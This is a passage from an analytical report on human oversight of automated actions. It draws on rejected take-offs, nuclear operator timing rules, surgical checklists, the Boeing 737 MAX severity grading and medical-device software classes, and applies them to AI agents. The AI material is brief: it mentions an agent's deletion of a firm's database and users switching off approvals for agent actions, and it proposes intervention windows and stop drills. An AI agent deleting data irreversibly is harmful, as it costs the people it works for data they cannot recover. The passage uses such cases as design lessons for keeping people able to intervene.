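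A rough calculation shows that rejecting a take-off is much more dangerous at high speed. The FAA estimates that crews of Western-built jets rejected about 143,000 take-offs up to the end of 2003, and counts 97 that ended in an overrun accident or serious incident, or about one in 1,500. If 2% of the rejections (about 2,900) began above 120 knots and nearly all the overruns came from these, about one in 30 high-speed rejections ended in an overrun. The 57 overruns classed as accidents killed more than 400 people.

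Of the 97 overruns, 55% involved a stop begun above V1 and 25% a stop begun at or below it. The speed is unknown for the rest. Because the 55% is a share of overruns, it does not give the chance that a stop begun above V1 will fail. Crews who stopped late but safely may have left no record. The 25% also matters, because starting to stop by V1 is enough only if the brakes, the runway and the crew perform as the calculation assumes. About a third of the 97 overruns happened on wet, snowy or icy runways.

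The FAA judges that the aircraft could have continued in about 52% of the events, though it concedes that nobody can be certain. Only about a fifth began with an engine failure or engine warning. The others began with burst tyres, vibrations, warning lights and other problems that are harder to interpret. This suggests that the crews mainly struggled to diagnose the problem. An engine failure has clear instrument readings and a rehearsed response, whereas a loud bang could be a tyre or something much worse.

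The industry distributed new training on rejected take-offs in 1993. Van Es compared 135 accidents and serious incidents from before and after the change, between 1980 and 2008, in which the stop began above V1. The rate of these events fell by about 25%, but more reliable engines, better tyres and the suppression of minor warnings could also explain the fall. The share of stops that were wrong in hindsight fell from 51% to 44%, but more cases were unclassified in the later period. The training seems to have done little to change what crews decide in those few seconds.

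### When stopping after V1 was right

In 90% of van Es's cases, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. Van Es still judged the decision to abandon the takeoff correct in about a third of them, since an overrun is better than taking off in an aircraft that cannot fly.

On 8 March 2017 an MD-83 airliner was taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), it reached its V1 of 158 mph (137 knots) about 5,000 feet down a 7,500-foot runway. The captain then tried to raise the nose, but it did not move because part of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up, had jammed. GlobalSpec reports that the captain rejected the take-off 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft left the runway at about 115 mph, crossed 950 feet of cleared ground, hit a fence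 and stopped beyond a road. One passenger had a minor injury.

Flight Safety Australia's *At the sharp end* quotes the investigators' finding that the captain's decision to stop was "both quick and appropriate". The investigators also praised the check airman, the pilot supervising the captain, for not taking the controls. If he had done so after that decision, the results "could have been catastrophic".

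Each outcome therefore has its own point of no return. When the captain pulled back on the controls, it was too late to keep the plane on the runway but not too late to avoid a crash at flying speed. The cleared ground beyond the runway, which the airport had upgraded to meet federal standards, gave the plane room to stop.

The exception is hard to apply because the crew must make a difficult diagnosis when they have the least time. The MD-83's captain had direct evidence, since he had tried to lift the nose and failed. Van Es describes another captain, at Frankfurt, who felt violent vibration after a bang and concluded that the aircraft was unsafe to fly, but the cause was a burst tyre. The aircraft happened to stop in time, but the rule would be useless if crews treated every alarming sensation as an exception.

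### Time available and time required in nuclear plants

Many reactor faults develop over minutes or hours, so before the plant runs, engineers can compare the time available for each action with the time it requires. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, presents this comparison as a timeline. It starts when operators receive a signal in the control room that a safety system is needed. It ends at the last moment when that system can start working in time for the plant to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can be held without further harm. In that time, the operators must detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out.

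The guidance adds a convention that operators should not have to do anything for about 30 minutes after the alarm. Suppose a safety system must start within 50 minutes of the alarm, and operators need 20 minutes to understand the fault and 15 to start the system by hand. The designer must assume that they begin the manual start at minute 30 rather than minute 20. They then finish at minute 45, which is acceptable. If understanding the fault takes 40 minutes, they finish at minute 55, and the design fails.

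The 30 minutes is a design rule intended to make engineers build safety systems that can cope unaided at the start. ONR says explicitly that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. Without this reasoning, there would be no grounds for using the number in another field.

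For faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, the British principles require automatic protection that needs no human help. Operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, but they must not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly while it is still needed. This protects the plant from a hasty diagnosis. A designer can also make the fault develop more slowly, for instance by providing enough cooling water that nobody has to add more in the first half-hour.

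The time allowed may be much less than 30 minutes when diagnosis is trivial. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already handling the load, can recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping.

In the United States, ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set the minimum times that a safety analysis had to allow for operators to respond. Designers used it to decide whether they could leave an action to a person or had to automate it. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant should validate and track its time limits. Engineers can estimate the time available by simulating the plant, as one US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report did for cases such as a leak after which operators must start a back-up water supply by hand.

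The time required is harder to establish because it depends on people. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers what staff must do outside the control room during a fire. It distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew completes it within the available time in one attempt out of three. It is reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high rate of success.

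To establish feasibility, a plant times a randomly chosen crew carrying out the action, from the first indication of fire to the check that the action worked. The crew must fetch its own tools during the timed drill. To establish reliability, the plant must allow extra time for what the drill leaves out. In a real fire the crew may meet smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve or a radio that cuts out, and some crews are slower than others.

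An expert panel convened by the NRC in 2004 suggested doubling the time measured in the drill, so an action that took 12 minutes would need at least 24 minutes available. The agency published the panel's reasoning as an illustration and did not make the factor a requirement. The factor of two is a judgement, and good data would be hard to get. An older NRC report found virtually no objective data on how operators behave in severe accidents, partly because such accidents are rare and partly because machines already perform most of the urgent safety actions.

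### The pause before the incision

A surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong knee gives the rest of the team almost no time to react. Nobody can slow the incision, but the team can pause before making it. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist covers the periods before, during and after the operation. It includes a "time out" just before the first incision, when everyone stops and the team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the site. Some hospitals already had a similar step. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* describes an earlier local list that ended with a "Final verification/Time out".

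The pause before incision comes when the team has all the information it will get and has not yet done anything irreversible. The team decides when to make the incision, so it controls how long it has to act. The pause guards against rare but serious mistakes. *Surgical checklists* reports more than 9,000 cases in the United States between 1990 and 2010 of errors that should never happen, such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving an object inside one. About a third of the patients suffered permanent injury and 6.6% died.

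It is less clear whether the checklist saves lives. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published results from about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in rich and poor countries. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a study of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario. Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted a checklist.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
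|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The first study found that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. In Ontario neither change was statistically significant.

One explanation for the Ontario result is that a checklist helps most where care was worse to begin with. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which found almost 30% lower odds of death after a Chilean hospital adopted the list, suggests this explanation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, is consistent with it. The review found a significant fall in complications in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and a significant fall in deaths in four of 18, all four outside developed countries.

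A lower starting point cannot be the whole explanation if the checklist prevents a fixed share of complications. A 36% reduction would have taken Ontario from 3.86% to about 2.5%, and a study of that size could hardly have missed it. So either the effect varies with the hospital or with how staff use the list, or the first study overstated it. The review supports both possibilities. Hospitals often introduced the checklist together with teamwork training, which may have produced some of the benefit, and only four of the 25 studies had a control group observed over the same period. Without one, researchers can't separate the checklist's effect from other improvements. Staff may also go through the list without paying attention. *Safety of surgery* notes that checklists often add to the workload of surgical teams.

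These studies tested the whole list and counted all deaths and complications, most of which have nothing to do with operating on the wrong patient or the wrong side, so they are weak evidence for or against the pause itself. The argument for the pause is that it takes perhaps a minute and comes at the last point where a mistake can be corrected without harming the patient. That argument holds only while people take the pause seriously. Users of Claude Code who had to approve every action often turned approval off, and a surgical team that had to pause before every stitch would probably stop listening.

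### When the window is too short

Competent review means noticing a problem, diagnosing it and acting on it, done by the people who will actually be on duty. If this takes longer than the intervention window, a person who is nominally in charge cannot prevent the failure. Either a person must make the decision earlier, or the act should not be automated.

In both aviation and nuclear power, people decide in advance when to stop. Before the aircraft moves, the crew knows its V1 and which faults justify a stop. Before a reactor runs, engineers have decided which conditions will shut it down. People set these rules while they have time to think, and whoever or whatever acts later only has to apply them. Organisations can do the same for an AI agent by having an accountable person set pre-authorised limits within which it may act without asking. This works only for situations that someone has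 foreseen. The MD-83's captain, for example, could not have learned what was wrong with the elevator from any rule written in advance.

In surgery, a person performs the irreversible act, and only after a delay. This is often the better choice for software, where the irreversible act is usually a single command and the designer sets the length of the window. In the database example, the engineer needs 15 minutes to respond. Applying the expert panel's factor of two raises the required window to 30 minutes, but the actual window is 20. The firm could run the check for dependent services when the agent schedules the deletion instead of 20 minutes before it happens. It could also keep the data recoverable for two days, as Railway now does, or let the agent prepare the deletion and have an engineer carry it out. Asking the engineer to respond faster is the weakest remedy, because it uses up the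 margin.

An organisation should measure its response times on people who are not expecting the test. Test pilots who know they are about to reject a take-off typically complete the stopping actions within a second, so the regulations add time for other pilots. Assumptions about reaction times can be badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX. A firm could test whether its engineers can stop an agent by sending a false alert at an inconvenient hour and timing how long they take to cancel a harmless test job.

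Sometimes an action cannot wait for a person, as when an agent finds an intruder in the network at night. Someone then has to have checked beforehand what else depends on the affected server and authorized the agent to disconnect it.

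## How bad a failure would be: severity grades in aircraft and medical devices

An organisation that reviews its automated actions will find many that nobody can undo, most of which will matter little. It can grade them by severity to identify the ones that matter. Aircraft designers have used such grades since the 1960s, and they assign them before a system is built.

### The functional hazard assessment

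Engineers begin a functional hazard assessment by listing what an aircraft must do, such as slow down after landing, regardless of which parts will do it. For each function and phase of flight, they ask what would happen if the function stopped working or worked when it shouldn't, and grade the effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, tells manufacturers to do this assessment early and update it as the design develops.

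The unwanted operation of a function can be far more serious than its loss. Thrust reversers, for example, direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway. If they fail to open on a long, dry runway, the crew still has the wheel brakes, so engineers might grade the failure as minor. If one opens by itself during the climb, the crew may lose control, which is catastrophic.

Each grade has a limit on how often the failure may occur, averaged over all the hours that the aircraft type will fly.

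| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
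| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

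A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will fly 75 million hours. A catastrophic failure that is as likely as the limit allows has about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. But if the aircraft had 100 possible failures, each that likely, there would be seven or eight disasters on average. The FAA says the limits are not targets for accident rates. It keeps them because aircraft designed using both the limits and engineering judgement have been acceptably safe in service.

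No test can directly confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, so the result depends on their assumption that the components fail independently. Because that assumption may be wrong, a second rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Failures that engineers cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, so a second sensor offers no protection against ice if both could freeze up together. The FAA allows exceptions for failures that any experienced engineer would agree could not realistically happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case. It also allows exceptions for single failures that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare operating or weather conditions.

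The severity grade also determines how carefully a manufacturer must work. Nobody can test every state of a complex computer system, so developers rely on disciplined methods for finding errors in requirements, design and code. They apply these methods more strictly where a malfunction would be worse. A good service record on similar equipment may be enough evidence for a major failure, but a hazardous or catastrophic one usually needs a detailed analysis. If the grade is too low, both the development methods and the evidence required will be too lax.

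### How the crew enters the grade

A prompt response from the crew can make a dangerous malfunction minor, so engineers often take it into account when they choose the grade. The FAA's guidance lets them do so once they have checked that the aircraft indicates the failure to the crew, and that the crew will recognise it and have a reasonable chance of doing what is needed in time. The response must not demand exceptional skill or strength, or so much work that other safety tasks suffer. Manufacturers consult pilots and human-factors specialists to judge these points, and in complicated cases may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight.

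When a failure needs immediate action, the crew must get a warning unless the aircraft's own behaviour, such as heavy shaking, provides one. The warning should be "rousing" and come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The loss of a warning is itself a failure, and manufacturers should grade it as major unless they can justify a different grade.

A weakness of this method is that it relies on the crew's response either completely or not at all. If the crew can recognise the failure and the workload is bearable, the analysis may treat the response as "satisfactorily accomplished". The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error, although nuclear engineers do so routinely.

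Giving full credit for the crew's response can hide a large risk. Suppose a malfunction occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate acceptable for a major failure, and destroys the aircraft if the crew responds too late. If one crew in 100 is too late, the malfunction destroys an aircraft once every 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be too late, and a manufacturer could not establish that by watching a few pilots in a simulator.

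### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

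Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), this grade assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft to take the extra force off the control column and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, consistent with FAA guidance. KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the first of the two crashes, adds that Boeing expected a correct response within three seconds.

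MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. A systematic study of how each component could fail would have exposed the danger, but KNKT found that Boeing had to carry out such a study only for failures graded hazardous or catastrophic. The assumption about pilots had lowered the grade to major, so Boeing did not have to do the study or use both sensors, although using both was possible.

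The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in March 2016 Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6, and could also act at lower speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same severity grade.

The simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, a false sensor reading would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews in both accidents had to deal with several problems and work out which came first, while the test pilots faced only one. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered the largest movement MCAS could make, but KNKT concluded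 that the stabiliser never reached that maximum of 2.5 degrees.

Boeing also had evidence that the failure was "major" only if the crew reacted quickly. In a July 2015 document, the company gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and found that a reaction slower than ten seconds was "catastrophic", because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. CBS News dates the test behind this finding to 2012. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing updated the document six times without sharing the result with the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes the committee's explanation that no specific rule required Boeing to do so. The result from one slow test pilot does not show how often airline pilots would react that slowly.

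Some Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, an employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

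### What pilots did not know

Airline pilots had no knowledge of MCAS to draw on, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual and training material. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia also lacked an alert that should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed.

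On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain cut off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. A different crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots reversed each movement until the last few, which they only partly countered, and the force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds (45 kg). The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

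In November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to cut off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of sensor fault and cut off the motor, as the directive instructed. By then the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down and hard to control, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Flight recorder data suggest that they later turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

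Only one of the three crews landed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they rule out the near-perfect response that full credit is based on.

### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Two covered existing designs, one for the 737 MAX and one for all other US-certified airliners. Under both, a manufacturer that had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a fault should consider every alert that might accompany it, and change the design, procedures or training if pilots might respond differently. In the third, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. In the other four, it called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, rules requiring the use of those methods, design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and a requirement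 to install such systems.

A manufacturer can follow the accepted method and still get the severity grade wrong. AIN's *Lion Air crash report cites failures Boeing FAA and crew* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that the methods for predicting how people respond to failures needed improvement.

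After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failures and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction. It tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and says that crew action should not replace proper design. These changes are improvements, but a severe result from a late response does not automatically raise the grade. The manufacturer may instead have to provide better warnings and examine the crew's response more closely, and a response that passes the checks still gets full credit.

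The new rule behind the guidance, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), is mainly about latent failures and consistent criteria across aircraft systems. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, all from 2014 or earlier, so the 2019 recommendations about pilots are not included.

### Software classes in medical devices

The international standard IEC 62304 divides medical-device software into three classes by the harm it could do. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B could cause a non-serious injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. The risk of one death is enough for class C, whereas the FAA reserves "catastrophic" for two or more deaths. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, explains that software counts as class C until someone classifies it, and that a whole system takes the class of its most dangerous component.

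As in aviation, the class determines how much work the manufacturer must do. For class A, it must document the requirements, test the complete system and record its release. For class B, it must also document the software's architecture and do more detailed checks. For class C, it must document the detailed design as well.

When choosing the class, a manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it doesn't have to estimate how often an undiscovered programming error will cause a failure. The class then depends on what could happen after the failure, and the manufacturer may take into account protections outside the software. These can include a mechanical stop, a second program running on its own hardware, or a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them, any of which can lower the class. The manufacturer must show that each protection works, which for a human check usually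 means tests with users.

A separate standard, ISO 14971, covers the risk of the device as a whole. It treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates the risk of each, and compares each risk with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds protections and evaluates the remaining risk. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* describes the software class as an output of this analysis and lists drug dose control as an example of class C.

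If a software error makes an infusion pump deliver morphine at 100 ml an hour instead of 2 ml, a 50 ml syringe empties in 30 minutes. The patient receives 25 hours' supply in that time and may stop breathing, so the software is class C. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical limit of 4 ml an hour, the pump can deliver at most twice the intended dose. If that could cause only a minor injury in the patients who use the pump, the class falls to B.

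A nurse's check would not lower it. The settings were correct when the nurse started the pump, and an hourly visit could come half an hour after the syringe had emptied. A person's check protects against a failure only if it covers the value that goes wrong and happens before the harm.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer would also estimate how often this could happen. If the error caused an overdose in one use out of 100,000, and staff failed to save one in ten of those patients, the pump would kill one patient per million uses, or two a year at two million uses a year. The severity class does not depend on how many hospitals use the pump.

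Even three classes may be more than manufacturers need. The Johner Institute recommends developing all software to the class C standard, partly because arguing over the class can take more time than a lower class would save. The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would combine classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), although the Johner Institute thinks the final edition may not be published until 2029.

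### Severe and irreversible are different things

A morphine overdose is severe, but staff who find the patient in time can help with breathing and give naloxone, an antidote. Some cancer drugs have no antidote. The software in both pumps is class C, because the class reflects how much harm is possible and not whether anyone could still reverse the overdose. The two properties can occur in any combination:

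| | People can restore the earlier state or compensate acceptably | People can do neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Low severity** | An agent gives a folder of files the wrong names, and a log shows the old ones | An agent deletes the only copy of an ordinary holiday photograph |
| **High severity** | A payroll error leaves 10,000 people unpaid for a day, and the employer pays them and covers their bank charges | A pump gives a fatal overdose of a drug that has no antidote |

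Severity alone would be a simpler criterion for where people must understand automated decisions. It would work fairly well in aviation and medicine, because the highest severity grades mostly involve deaths, which are irreversible. Engineers can also grade how severe a function's failure would be before designing the system, whereas reversibility depends on details such as backups and who can access them.

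Outside those fields, severity alone would often be a poor guide to which decisions people must understand. The employer in the table needs a tested way to correct the payroll more than it needs staff who can follow every calculation. Small irreversible losses can also add up. An agent that reveals one trivial fact about a customer in each of a million messages might do only minor harm each time, but together the messages could be a serious breach of privacy. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for minor failures that become dangerous in combination, but it means failures on one aircraft, and a company would have to count failures across all its agents.

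A severity scale also covers only the kinds of harm that matter in its field. The deletion of PocketOS's database would rate as "no safety effect" on the FAA's scale. A company that uses AI agents needs its own scale, with grades for lost money, lost data and breaches of confidentiality as well as injuries.

Boeing graded unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as no worse than major because it assumed that pilots would deal with it. A rule that required human understanding only for catastrophic failures would have missed MCAS, and pilots would have flown without knowing about it, as they did. An organisation that uses severity to decide where it needs people must first grade each failure as if nobody will intervene. It can then grade the failure again with the expected human response. For MCAS, the grade falls from catastrophic to major, so the safety of everyone on board depends on what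 the pilots understand and how quickly they act.

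## Methods for finding the actions on which safety depends

A severity grade can show that safety depends on a person's response, as it did for MCAS, but not how much. Nuclear engineers estimate the degree of dependence by calculating how much more dangerous a plant would become if its operators stopped performing a particular action. They can then rank the actions and concentrate design work, training and tests on the highest-ranked ones.

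### Probabilistic risk assessment

The ranking comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often a plant is likely to have a serious accident. Analysts list the initiating events that could start one, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each happens. They then work out which further equipment or human failures would turn each event into an accident. Multiplying an event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures that follow it gives the frequency of that combination, and adding up these frequencies gives the total risk. For reactors, the total is usually the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the fuel.

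Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if analysts allow for failures with a common cause. Two operators who each miss a fault one time in 100 will both miss it one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading gauge, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

### Two measures of importance

Suppose a plant's total risk is 10⁻⁶ a year, or one accident in a million years. A tenth of that risk comes from a single combination of events. An event that happens once in 100 years coincides with an equipment failure that has a probability of one in 1,000, and the operator then fails to start a pump by hand, which happens one time in 100. The frequency of this combination is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ a year.

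Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of present risk that comes from combinations in which the action fails. Here it is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 0.1.

Risk achievement worth is the total risk if the action always fails, divided by the present total. If the operator never starts the pump, the combination's frequency rises to 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻⁵. The rest of the plant's risk, 9 × 10⁻⁷, stays the same. The new total is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, so the risk achievement worth is 10.9.

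The two measures respond differently when the operator gets better or worse at the task:

| How often the operator fails | Total risk per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 12.1 |

The action in the last row contributes little to the risk because the operator is so good at it. If the operator lost that ability, the risk would be 12 times as high. A manager who looked only at Fussell-Vesely importance would conclude that the operator hardly matters, and might cut the training. A high value for risk achievement worth identifies an ability worth keeping even when errors are rare. Automation makes this more important, because skills fade when people seldom use them.

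Fussell-Vesely importance is better than risk achievement worth for finding actions that people already perform badly. An action that fails half the time cannot have a risk achievement worth above 2, even if it contributes to every possible accident, because the risk can at most double if the action always fails.

The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, 2007) uses both Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and takes the more cautious result. One reason is that an error in estimating human reliability moves the two measures in opposite directions. If analysts estimate that the operator fails 1 time in 100 when the true rate is 1 in 10, they will understate Fussell-Vesely importance but overstate risk achievement worth, so the action is still likely to get attention.

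A ratio can mislead when the starting risk is very low, because a risk 12 times higher may still be acceptable. The NRC's thresholds therefore also depend on the plant's total risk. For risk achievement worth, an action gets the most detailed review if the core damage frequency would be roughly 10⁻⁴ a year or more when the action always fails, and a lighter review if it would be at least about 10⁻⁵. The operator's action in the example would fall just above the lower threshold.

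Adding up risk in this way works because every accident in the total is of the same kind, serious damage to a reactor core, which nobody can undo. A company that wanted to rank human actions around its AI agents would first have to choose one outcome to count, such as the permanent loss of customer records, so that easily repaired errors did not dominate the ranking.

### What the NRC expects for important actions

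For new plants and major redesigns, reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), which is guidance and not legally binding. Applicants list important human actions, partly from the risk assessment. They add every action that their accident analyses rely on, even if the risk assessment ranks it low, and any action people would take in place of digital controls if a common fault disabled them. Applicants should start this work early, while they can still change the design.

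Designers then use the list to decide whether a person or a machine should perform each action, and to check that the people on duty would have enough time and attention for it. For the most important changes to existing plants, the NRC expects operators to have information that shows when an action is necessary, whether they have performed it correctly and when they can stop. It also suggests that procedures have a second person independently check the result.

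Designers may test only a sample of the control room's displays and controls, but the NRC wants the sample to include every important human action. It should also cover times when operators must monitor an important automatic system, and faults that no procedure quite fits. One such fault is a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would reveal it have also failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so the operators have to reason from their knowledge of the plant. Applicants should not fill the tests with scenarios they expect to go well.

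Under the guidance on plant changes, the tests should use more than one crew, made up of people who will do the job, not trainers or engineers. Observers record whether the crews succeed, how long they take and what errors they make. Once the change is in service, the plant should keep checking that operators have the necessary skills, for instance during regular simulator training. The NRC does not expect the plant to repeat all the tests, but wants it to detect any decline before safety suffers.

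Reviewers also assess a human action separately from the change that introduced it. A plant might install better pumps and, in the same project, replace an automatic valve with a manual one. Total risk could fall even though safety would now depend heavily on whoever turns the valve. The same could happen at a company that adopts a more reliable AI agent and dismisses all but one of the people who can repair its mistakes.

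*Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (Park, Mortenson and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes two opposite criticisms of NUREG-1764. The first is that it is too conservative. In one pilot project, its results were far more cautious than those of other risk assessments. The second is that it may miss actions that are critical to safety but score low on the importance measures. For example, a technician who forgets to reopen a valve after a test creates a latent failure, a fault that nobody notices until an emergency in which the plant needs the valve.

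### Whether anyone can put a number on human error

Fussell-Vesely importance depends on an estimate of how often people fail. Specialists in human reliability typically start with a basic probability for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. If a practised operator normally skips a step one time in 1,000 and stress makes this ten times as likely, the estimate is one in 100. The specialists consider both errors of omission, in which someone fails to act, and errors of commission, in which someone does the wrong thing. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that scarce data and reliance on expert judgement are still problems in the field.

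Aviation regulators have not adopted these numbers. In *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022), the FAA did not consider it feasible to assess crew errors quantitatively. The final 2024 text adds the word "currently", which leaves room for the agency to change its position. More importantly, the FAA removed a sentence from the draft that said manufacturers did not have to consider the hazards of a crew omitting a reasonable task or doing it wrongly, and it added pilots' response time to the things manufacturers should consider.

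The disagreement may come partly from differences between the industries. A nuclear plant can test its own crews on a simulator of its control room, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to predict the behaviour of pilots with different training at many airlines. The FAA noted in a 2013 rule that the design of the flight deck may affect how often crews make errors, so an error rate measured on one aircraft may not apply to another.

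The FAA is right that the numbers are weak. But a manufacturer that takes full credit for the crew's response is in effect assuming an error probability of zero, which is a worse estimate than an expert's guess. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Predictive Flightcrew HEA* (2024) describes the general components of a process for predicting errors without assigning probabilities, and offers it as a resource that companies may adapt.

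The most useful figure for deciding where people need to keep an ability is the total risk if the operator always fails. In the example, this is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ in every row of the table. Analysts can calculate it from how often the event and the equipment failure occur, without estimating human error. Both industries could therefore calculate it even while they disagree about how often people make errors.

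### Numbers for AI systems

An AI agent's error rate is in one respect easier to measure than a person's, because a company can run the agent thousands of times on copies of a system. If the agent completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate on such tasks is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 100 therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000, which is more drills than any human crew could do.

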